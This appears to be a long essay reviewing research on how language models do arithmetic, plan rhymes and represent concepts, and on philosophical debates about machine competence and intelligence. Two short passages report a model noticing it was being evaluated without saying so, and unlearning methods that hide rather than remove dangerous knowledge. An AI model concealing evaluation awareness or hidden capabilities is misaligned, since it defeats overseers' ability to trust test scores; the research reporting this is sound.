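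None of these rules could answer 226 − 68 alone, but the model combines them. Each active neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers it favours, without ruling out the others, and the right answer usually gets the highest total. Few answers fit several rules at once. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, 16 are even and only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8. A rule for a different range could favour 158 over the other two.

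The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could get its input from the two-unit dial, and one that responds to a range could get it from the ruler, so the heuristics may be pieces of the trigonometric method. This seems plausible for GPT-J, but the helix for the total explains less in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the Llama model probably uses modified methods. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of a wider mixture.

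Describing a model as "a bag of heuristics" predicts very little about its performance until someone has measured how widely each heuristic applies, though people often use the phrase as a verdict. The addition rule for numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives the last digit of their sum however long the numbers are, and 55 such rules would cover every pair of last digits. The rough estimate applies much less widely, because it has to be right to within about 5 whatever the size of the sum. Two-digit numbers add up to at most 198, while ten-digit numbers add up to as much as 20 billion. A model that relied on these two paths alone should therefore fail on long numbers, probably with the first and last digits right and some in the middle wrong.

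That forecast applies only if the model must answer in one step. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that language models cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but can solve more of them if they write out their working. A model that adds one column at a time only has to do small sums and keep track of the carry. Levesque's Book B works this way, and he counted it as addition. Heuristics that handle long sums poorly in a single pass can therefore be part of a complete method when the model writes out its working.

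Accuracy also depends on how the rules combine. Suppose three rules each favour the right answer 90% of the time, and the model goes with the majority. The majority is right 97.2% of the time if the rules fail independently, but only 90% of the time if they all fail on the same sums. Nikankin and colleagues found considerable overlap between rules. When they switched off every neuron that followed one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by only 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer.

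The researchers also tested whether failures in Llama3-8B's heuristics explain its wrong answers, by comparing 50 sums it got right with 50 it got wrong. They thought too few neurons might have a heuristic that applied to the sums it got wrong, but those sums had slightly more of these neurons. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker for the sums it got wrong. Knowing the heuristics is therefore much more useful for explaining why the model can do arithmetic than for predicting which sums it will get wrong.

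The tiny networks replaced memorised answers with a general method during training. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in saved copies of the language model Pythia-6.9B and did not find one. In the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, saved 23,000 steps into a training run of 143,000, heuristics already produced most of the correct answers, and later training only refined them. The researchers inferred that better mathematics might require fundamental changes to training or design. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, which is arguably such a change. The models' mathematics has improved greatly, though they may still add 36 and 59 by heuristics.

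### Can heuristics amount to competence?

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes two camps among people who study these models. One camp holds that success at tasks such as reasoning is enough to show that a model has the corresponding ability. The other holds that no amount of success would show this, because the models succeed in the wrong way. Some in the second camp treat the models as little more than lookup tables with an element of chance.

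Yetman argues that language models at least sometimes use representations, internal stand-ins for the things they deal with. He gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it makes the system's behaviour towards the thing robust, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it.
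- The state is part of the mechanism that causes the behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the factory that printed it. It represents only the streets to someone walking through the city, because the walker never acts on the information about ink. Behaviour can also be robust without being successful. Someone who always reads the map in the wrong direction still has a map, even though they consistently get lost.

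GPT-J's dials meet most of these conditions for two-digit addition. They carry information about the numbers being added, and changing them changes the answer as predicted. Their robustness is less certain. The model's internal numbers jump abruptly at 100, as if it handled three-digit numbers separately. Numbers produced by the helix formula had about 95% of the effect of the model's actual internal numbers when the task was to subtract 23, but only 66% when it was to multiply by 1.5. GPT-J seems to use something extra for multiplication, whereas a person's idea of 36 is the same whether they add to it or multiply it.

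Millière and Rathkopf hold that competence depends on how general and flexible a system's computations are. A collection of heuristics falls between a table of memorised sums and a general procedure, and much of the dispute is about how large the task is. Llama3.1-8B gets 98% of two-digit sums right, and it is very unlikely to have answered most of them by looking up a stored sum. It is reasonable to call it competent at adding two-digit numbers, and also to deny that it can add if adding means handling numbers of any length. Once both sides say which task they mean, they can test whether the model can do it. Someone who still refuses to call the model competent because of its method alone is making a claim like Block's about what competence is.

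### A board game and the solar system

Heuristics can also produce something that looks more like knowledge of a world. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of their own. They never gave the network the rules or showed it a board. It learned to produce legal next moves almost without error, and the researchers could use probes to recover the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers.

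Li and colleagues then edited those numbers as if a disc had changed colour. The network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have produced that board, so memorised sequences of moves could not explain the result. Many readers, with good reason, raised their estimate of what such networks learn.

A later report from 2024, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that the network works out the board using many separate heuristics. A typical heuristic concerns one move and a few nearby squares. For example, if a player has just taken a particular square and the next two in the line are occupied, the heuristic marks certain discs as flipped. This finding changes the picture of the network's method but doesn't contradict Li's result, since a network can keep track of a board and still update it with many local rules. Nikankin and colleagues accept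 that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, but they doubt that any set of heuristics could cover every possible sum.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a more discouraging result in 2025. They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became very accurate at predicting where each planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to output the force acting on a planet. In Newton's theory, that force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

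*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the forces the network produced. The formula they found looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had learned to continue orbits without learning the one law that explains them all. People had expected more because its predictions were accurate, but requiring it to learn the law is a demanding standard, since astronomers also predicted the planets' positions well for centuries before Newton.

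The same team tested networks trained on Othello. When trained further to draw the board, a network often got some squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. This seems to conflict with Li's finding that a probe can read the whole board from the network, but Yetman's conditions suggest how both could be true. A network may carry information about every square but, when it learns a new task, rely mainly on the distinctions that mattered for the old one. Anyone who wants to use the network for another task, such as counting discs, should therefore give more weight to Vafa's result than to the probes.

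### Planning a rhyme

A language model can consider words beyond the next one, although many people assumed it couldn't because it produces one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they inserted activity representing "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model ended its line with "green".

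Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders cannot examine. They looked for the same thing in 23 open models with a simpler method. They averaged a model's internal numbers at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference only at the end of the first line was enough to change the rhyme several words later.

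Pushing the model towards a different rhyme also changed the words leading up to it. Given a first line about a house of reddish brick, Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, wrote that the house had stood for years "enduring every trick". When the researchers pushed it towards the other rhyme, the house endured "sun and rain". To test whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending, they removed the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the last word again. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, although there was no longer a first line to rhyme with.

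Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in every model they tested, including those with a billion adjustable numbers, which are tiny by current standards. They also found them when models answered questions. When they pushed a model towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye", it switched from "an" to "a" before the noun.

These results should settle that language models can look ahead, as the chess findings should for networks that play without search. They are much weaker evidence that any particular model is intelligent. If even the smallest models plan a rhyme, finding that a large one does so hardly distinguishes it from them, though the effect was stronger in larger models. The plans are also short, usually reaching only to the end of a line, so preparing for "rabbit" doesn't show whether a model can plan a novel.

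### Can people understand single neurons?

Findings like these took a lot of work, and each covered only one small task. Researchers could go faster if each neuron had one recognisable function, but for years the evidence suggested otherwise. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

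Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons need be no more complicated than those built from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A project he started in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model.

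Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He sees this as a single job that has branched out, but someone stricter might count two jobs.

His colleagues tested the idea on another open model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activity in most of the model's neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions.

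Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron promotes the word "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

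The most useful criticism for judging a whole system is about the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for a single token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, nobody could predict what the model would do next by reading 286,000 labels, as one can by reading ELIZA's few pages of rules.

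*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished model designs. The post considers it fairly safe to assume that some of it does.

### How far an explanation reaches

An observer who finds that a system uses a narrow method has to ask whether it also has another way of doing the task. Interpretability reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the heads' combined effect on addition, and formulas for the most important neurons reproduce about 75% of those neurons' effect. The rest may be noise or may include a second method. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

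Findings about one task also transfer poorly to others. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were important for that operation alone, so explaining addition leaves much of subtraction unexplained. Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect on rhymes in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which recovered 59% to 93% of it in the examples tested. Those heads contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question.

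Newer methods try to capture more of a model's internal state by translating it into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's internal numbers in a sentence or two, and a third to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention it. This matters when interpreting test scores, because a system that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

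These tools may also miss most of what happens inside a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The researchers found that these concepts make up a small, privileged part of the model's processing, on top of much more automatic activity. The heuristics for adding 36 and 59 probably belong to the automatic part, which would help to explain why Claude described the method taught in school.

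Looking inside a model can also show that its failure on a test is misleading. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then confirm that it does badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined such models and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, someone who saw only the low scores would underestimate what those models could do.

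## Whether a method unlike ours counts against a system

The language model GPT-J adds 36 and 59 with something like a ruler and a set of dials. Nobody learns to add that way at school, and some people would take the difference as proof that GPT-J only appears to add. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. A mechanistic chauvinist concludes that a model's solution lacks generality solely because its method differs substantially from the human one, even though the model does at least as well as people.

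### Different methods and narrow methods

Block used a story about Martians to suggest that a mind could work quite differently from ours and still be intelligent. Millière and Rathkopf propose judging a computation by the range of cases it covers and how flexibly it handles new ones. The tiny network that adds on a clock face does well by this standard, and a table of memorised answers does badly, although the table is much closer to how most people multiply 7 by 8.

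Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language and language models learn from text that people wrote. They agree that researchers have to start from human abilities. But they borrow from the philosopher Ali Boyle the idea that researchers can use a human ability to decide what to look for without requiring what they find to match it. If someone defines addition as a process in neurons, silicon machines cannot add by definition, and no experiment could bear on whether they do. As researchers learn how models work, they may find abilities that have no human counterpart.

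Researchers who study animal cognition already work this way. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes how they began with primates, birds and dolphins, moved on to bees and octopuses, and now look for cognition even in bacteria and slime moulds, which have no neurons.

A difference in method still deserves some weight. We have watched people use human methods on a very wide range of tasks, which gives us some reason to expect a machine that shared those methods to handle many of them too. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to work much as people do or in some other way. She gives it a 90% chance of coping with a new field if it works as people do, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 70%, and it falls to 50% when she learns that the system's method is unlike ours. She has lost a reason for confidence, but she has no evidence that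 the method is narrow, and she can regain confidence if she tests the system in the new field and it does well.

The difference also affects which tests she can use. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that exams written for people, such as medical licensing exams, rest on assumptions that may fail for machines, which are better at memorising and at exploiting shortcuts. An exam can test a doctor on only a few hundred facts because a doctor who knows those usually knows many others and can treat a patient. The same marks support a much weaker conclusion about a model that may have been trained on the question bank.

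### "It is just predicting the next word"

Critics often express the complaint about method in a phrase such as "autocomplete on steroids". In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) collect several examples and object to the claim that a system is "just" what such a phrase describes. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is still worth a hundred dollars.

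In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) named the redescription fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a system cannot have an ability because its workings can also be described in less impressive terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a set of firing neurons.

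Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that predicting the next word is only the first stage of a language model's training. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They add that the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system came to do. Evolution, for example, shaped people according to how many descendants their ancestors left, but people also do things, such as crosswords, that are poorly described as trying to leave descendants.

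A careful critic can avoid the fallacy. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sorts the better arguments by the facts they are based on and by what those facts are supposed to prove.

| Fact the critic cites | "We need not assume a mind" | "There cannot be a mind" |
|---|---|---|
| How the model learned | It describes feelings because it learned from text in which people describe theirs | It never learned language by working out what other speakers meant, so it cannot understand |
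| How the model works | Its apparent assertions are successful predictions of the next word, so it needs no beliefs | It multiplies matrices and has no body, so it cannot feel pain |

The arguments in the last column depend on disputed theories, since nobody has established that pain requires a body or that understanding requires a particular history. Some of the facts are uncertain too. For example, a model trained on people's reactions to its answers may well have learned to track what its readers think.

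The stronger case against crediting a model with reasoning is that its training text includes an enormous amount of reasoning. Any system good at continuing such text will produce passages that look like reasoning, whether or not it reasons. The model's training therefore explains its output completely, and anyone who also credits it with reasoning is assuming more than they need to.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the simpler one is better. Often they do not compete. We can explain why a woman picked up her umbrella by describing her neurons or by saying that she expected rain, and most people accept both. Similarly, predicting a word can involve reasoning. A good way to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is to draw the inference, and nothing about the training goal prevents a model from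 learning to do so.

They also doubt that the simpler explanation is better, because it predicts so little. Suppose a model correctly says where a character in a story will look for a toy that someone moved while she was out. If the model can keep track of what people believe, it should also cope with reworded versions of the story. If it is matching surface patterns, it should fail on some of them. The model is predicting the next word in both cases, so describing it that way doesn't help us predict which result we will see.

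That is why "predicts the next word" cannot be treated as a narrow method in the earlier calculations about explaining away. An observer might assign a probability of 0.1 to the model using a lookup table, 0.5 to a collection of shallow patterns and 0.4 to a general procedure. If she then learns that the model predicts the next word, she should not change these probabilities, because it could do so by any of the three methods.

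Cappelen and Dever start instead with what anyone can observe. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers it. They argue that whatever reliably answers questions knows things, whatever knows things has beliefs, and answering is an action with a goal. They conclude from such steps that ChatGPT is a complete thinking and speaking agent. They offer this as strong evidence, not proof, so the mere possibility of a machine like Block's does not defeat their argument.

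Cappelen and Dever defend the starting point by saying that people are right about what has a mind well over 99% of the time. But people built that record by judging other people, animals, trees and refrigerators. Until recently they had met nothing mindless that could hold a long conversation, so the record is little evidence of whether such a thing would fool them. Cappelen and Dever reply that the early chatbot ELIZA fooled people only briefly, but ELIZA's rules were short and public.

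Cappelen and Dever have a better argument about method. They imagine a mathematician who works as Clever Hans did, by watching his audience. He starts to draw a line on the blackboard and continues it when he sees their eyes light up. He proves small results this way, then uses them to prove theorems. Cappelen and Dever would call him a mathematician because he can do so much more with his trick than the horse could. Pfungst would have tested him by asking him to work in an empty room. If he failed there, the ability would belong to him and his audience together. Cappelen and Dever could accept that, since they think people rely on others for many of their abilities. They agree that ELIZA's method counts against it, because the method is so inflexible. Although they begin with behaviour, they end up close to Millière and Rathkopf's standard.

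### What survives of the argument

Facts about training can still weaken particular pieces of evidence. A model that has read many descriptions of pain and joy will describe them fluently whether or not it feels anything, so its reports are weak evidence either way. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this, and Millière and Buckner likewise find it unremarkable that a model can suggest plausible chess moves if it has read thousands of games.

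The steps a model writes before its answer deserve similar caution. When a person writes a proof, they normally use each line to reach the next. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of a model's written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its answer is right, and that training on invalid or nonsensical steps can improve results. The written steps may therefore be a poor guide to the model's method, but this doesn't make a correct answer to a new problem any less correct.

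A more precise version of the complaint also still stands. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who thinks that models fill in gaps between memorised examples. Such a model should succeed on tasks close to its training data and fail on distant ones. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on his son says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash, which is the kind of mistake the sceptic would predict.

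Sceptics have difficulty saying how far a task must be from the training data before they expect the system to fail. If they count even the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as filling in gaps, because its ideas were already known, their theory predicts very few failures.

### Morgan's canon

Psychologists had a similar argument about animals in the 1890s. Lloyd Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan knew that the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and gradually learned to repeat what worked, but a visitor might have thought it understood latches. Under Morgan's canon of 1894, which Geirhos and colleagues adapted for machines, psychologists should never credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it.

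*Morgan's Canon* (2019) says that many people misrepresent the canon as a preference for simpler explanations, and traces this misreading back to 1896. The canon can conflict with a preference for simplicity. If an animal solves a hundred different puzzles, a hundred separate accidents may be a much more complicated explanation than a single act of understanding. In 1903 Morgan reworded the canon so that it applied only where lower processes can "fairly" explain what the animal does.

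The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that the canon discourages people from crediting an animal with too much but makes them more likely to credit it with too little. Millière and Rathkopf quote his remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

Clatterbuck and Sober find a good argument for the canon in two of Morgan's other beliefs. He thought any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower ones, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. So if a lower faculty already produces some behaviour, that behaviour is no reason to think a higher one evolved as well.

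Neither belief applies easily to machines. Language models could write passable essays before they could reliably count the letters in "strawberry", so they do not acquire abilities in the order animals did. Training can also produce a general method even when a cruder one already gives the right answers, as it did in the clock-face network.

Millière and Buckner's 2024 paper keeps the useful part of the canon by suggesting that researchers first try to refute the crudest explanation, that the machine retrieves stored answers. Shieber's arithmetic already refutes that explanation for long, open conversations, but not for published exams.

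### Judging people by the same standard

Any comparison with people needs an accurate picture of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics have examined machines' scores closely but have hardly looked at how researchers choose and score the human participants. It adopts Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, a critic who imagines that any competent reader would get every misleading pair in the HANS test right holds machines to a standard that the human volunteers did not meet.

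Buckner, in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, finds biased comparisons behind four common complaints about neural networks: that they need too much data, break easily, are opaque, and learn to collect rewards instead of solving the problem. The complaint about data depends partly on how one counts. A child who turns a cup over for a minute sees it from hundreds of angles, and a critic who counts this as one example makes the child look like a much faster learner. The gap is real for language, however, where models take in orders of magnitude more words than any child, according to Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey.

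People also rely on heuristics that sometimes fail. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's. Early language models often did the same, and Grzankowski and colleagues think the mistake about the surgeon may have a similar cause. People are more willing to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and they find a logic puzzle easier when it is about under-age drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found both patterns in language models, which were also less confident about the problems that took people longer.

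Models make some of the same reasoning mistakes as people, and psychologists do not conclude from these mistakes that people cannot reason. Anyone who treats such a mistake as proof that a model cannot reason therefore has to explain why it does not prove the same about people. The shared mistakes do not show that models reason as people do, because different causes can produce the same mistake.

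### A general factor without a general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number, the general factor. Two theories explain the pattern without the obvious assumption that each person has some amount of one general ability that every test draws on. If that assumption were right, a machine made of many specialised methods would lack something that people have.

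Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the first, mutualism, in 2006. They suppose that a child has many separate abilities and that growth in one helps the others. A larger vocabulary makes explanations easier to follow, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. When growth levels off, the level of ability *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + the sum of *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ over all the other abilities *j*

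Here *K*ᵢ is the level the ability would have reached alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much it gains from ability *j*.

If two abilities help each other with *M* = 0.2, a child who would have reached 12 in each without this help reaches 15 in each. Another child, who would have reached 24 and 12, reaches 27.5 and 17.5. The second child is better at both, although the two children started with the same potential in the second ability. If potentials are unrelated and equally variable across many children, the two abilities will correlate at about 0.38. With ten abilities, *M* = 0.08 is enough to give every pair a correlation of 0.58. A psychologist who tested these children would find a strong general factor even though no child would have a general ability.

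Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published the second theory, process overlap, in 2016. They argue that every test draws on several mental processes and that different tests draw on overlapping sets. In a simplified case, there are three unrelated processes, A, B and C. One test uses A and B, another uses B and C, and a third uses A and C. If each score is the sum of two equally variable processes, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, even though no process is common to all three.

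In the full theory, many tests depend on keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions, and a weakness there limits the whole result even when other processes are strong. Someone who manages that part of a question half the time and knows the vocabulary 98% of the time will answer correctly only about 49% of the time, and learning more vocabulary would hardly help. On this view, the general factor summarises how the tests overlap and does not cause anyone's score.

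Neither theory is settled, and many psychologists still believe in a general ability. All three explanations predict the correlations, so the correlations alone cannot show which is right. But the two theories undermine the argument that a machine with only specialised methods cannot have general intelligence, because people may have only specialised methods too.

Neither theory shows that any machine has general intelligence. Both require abilities that help one another or share parts, which a program that merely bundles a chess engine with a translator lacks. Mutualism suggests checking whether training a model in one subject improves its work in another. Mueller and colleagues found a hint of this, since training on computer code seemed to help with judging inferences.

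The general factor also describes differences between people, so we can't assume that it applies to machines. If two tests have a correlation of 0.6, a person who scores two standard deviations above average on one should score about 1.2 standard deviations above average on the other. An observer who made the same prediction about a machine would be assuming that its abilities are correlated as ours are.

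### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that machine abilities are probably not correlated the way human abilities are. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it does not, whether outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI the strangest we have encountered. They expect it to combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make.

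On this view, an odd failure does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples comes from image recognition, where changes too small for people to see can make a network mislabel a picture. Critics took this as evidence that such networks had never learned what the objects were. In 2019, however, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the networks were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to the ones people make with optical illusions. A creature immune to the illusions might find those mistakes ridiculous, but nobody treats them as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

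Excelling at one kind of test doesn't establish general intelligence either. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows human-level general intelligence. Even if people with high scores tend to have wider abilities, the same may not be true of language models.

They also doubt that general intelligence is a single thing, even in people, relying partly on Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly with one another. This part of their case is weak, because the positive correlations between mental tests are among the best-established findings in psychology. Their doubt does not require Gardner's view, since the theories of mutualism and process overlap explain how the correlations could exist without a single ability behind them.

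They also argue that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary, because there are many equally reasonable ways to weight the possible goals and environments. That seems right when each of two systems is better than the other at some things. But if one does at least as well at everything and better at some things, every reasonable weighting will put it ahead. They grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

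"Strange intelligence" could become an excuse for any failure, much like von Osten's theory about Clever Hans's hearing. Cappelen and Dever suggest judging a failure by how hard the case was. Someone who adds 3477 and 2508 and gets 5975 has made a slip in a hard case, but someone who adds 1 and 1 and gets 3 may not be able to add at all. The cases that are hard for a machine may differ from those that are hard for us, so researchers have to map its failures to find out which ones are hard for it.

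Cappelen and Dever also imagine a gang whose safecracker fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, the gang can choose its banks accordingly. If his failures follow no pattern, the gang can say only that he opens some safes and not others, which is little help in planning a robbery. A strange failure should likewise lower an observer's estimate of how well a system will do on tasks that share the failure's cause. Until she knows the cause, she has to guess how many tasks those are.

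## Definitions and tests that take the method into account

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of intelligence leaves open whether it matters how a system achieves its goals. Under the best-known mathematical definition, a system's method has no bearing on how intelligent it is.

### Reward in every possible environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from experts' informal definitions and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts, observes and receives rewards. An environment is whatever responds to it, such as a game, a maze or a conversation. The intelligence of an agent *π* is

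Υ(*π*) = the sum of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*) over all environments *μ*

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

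The weighting favours agents that try simple explanations first. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

Legg and Hutter rank some simple agents to show that the formula gives sensible results. The lowest-ranked agent acts at random. A better one keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that earned the most reward. It still does badly in an environment that gives reward only when the agent changes its action from one turn to the next, because it does not take its last action into account. An agent with a longer memory succeeds in that environment.

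Deep Blue ranks below even the first of these table-keepers, because it would fail in nearly every environment except chess, and chess adds almost nothing to the total. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 1 part in 10³⁰¹, while a game that took 20 bits could add about a millionth.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. By this measure, the most intelligent agent possible therefore relies on brute-force search.

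Legg and Hutter respond to Block's lookup table by saying that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it really does well in a wide range of environments.

They also refuse to add a limit on computing resources to the definition. Mentioning such limits is superfluous if they are an unavoidable part of reality. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the machines that run on it unintelligent because they used too much computing power. Nor would we call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

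The rat example shows only that efficiency adds nothing once we know what an agent can do. We never know this completely, since nobody can calculate *K* in general or run an agent in infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter themselves rely on method when they discuss evidence. They reject IQ tests for machines because a machine might be a collection of special programs for common IQ questions and be nearly useless at anything else. So even someone who leaves method out of the definition of intelligence may still need it to interpret a score.

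### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that skill alone is the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or supply unlimited training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good action for each of a vast number of situations in a video game, and in any new situation copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike its data.

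He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

to a system's score, and the score is an average over tasks, weighted by how much we value each one.

Skill is how well the system does the task after training. Prior knowledge is the share of a solution that the system contains before training starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, so repeating what it has already learned adds no experience.

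Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to depart from the simplest rule that handles the training examples. In one of Chollet's illustrations, a system learns that the label for −0.75 is "false" and the label for 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is to label positive numbers "true", but this fails on the next case, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A system that remembered both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get this case right.

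Two systems might both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, starting with prior knowledge of 0.1. If the first needs 0.3 units of experience, the task adds 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1, to its score. If the second needs 0.7 units, the task adds 0.5. A system that starts with a complete solution gets nothing, because the task's generalisation difficulty for that system is zero.

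| System | Legg and Hutter's measure | Chollet's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Block's lookup table | Very low, because it can only converse | About zero, because its builders supplied every answer |
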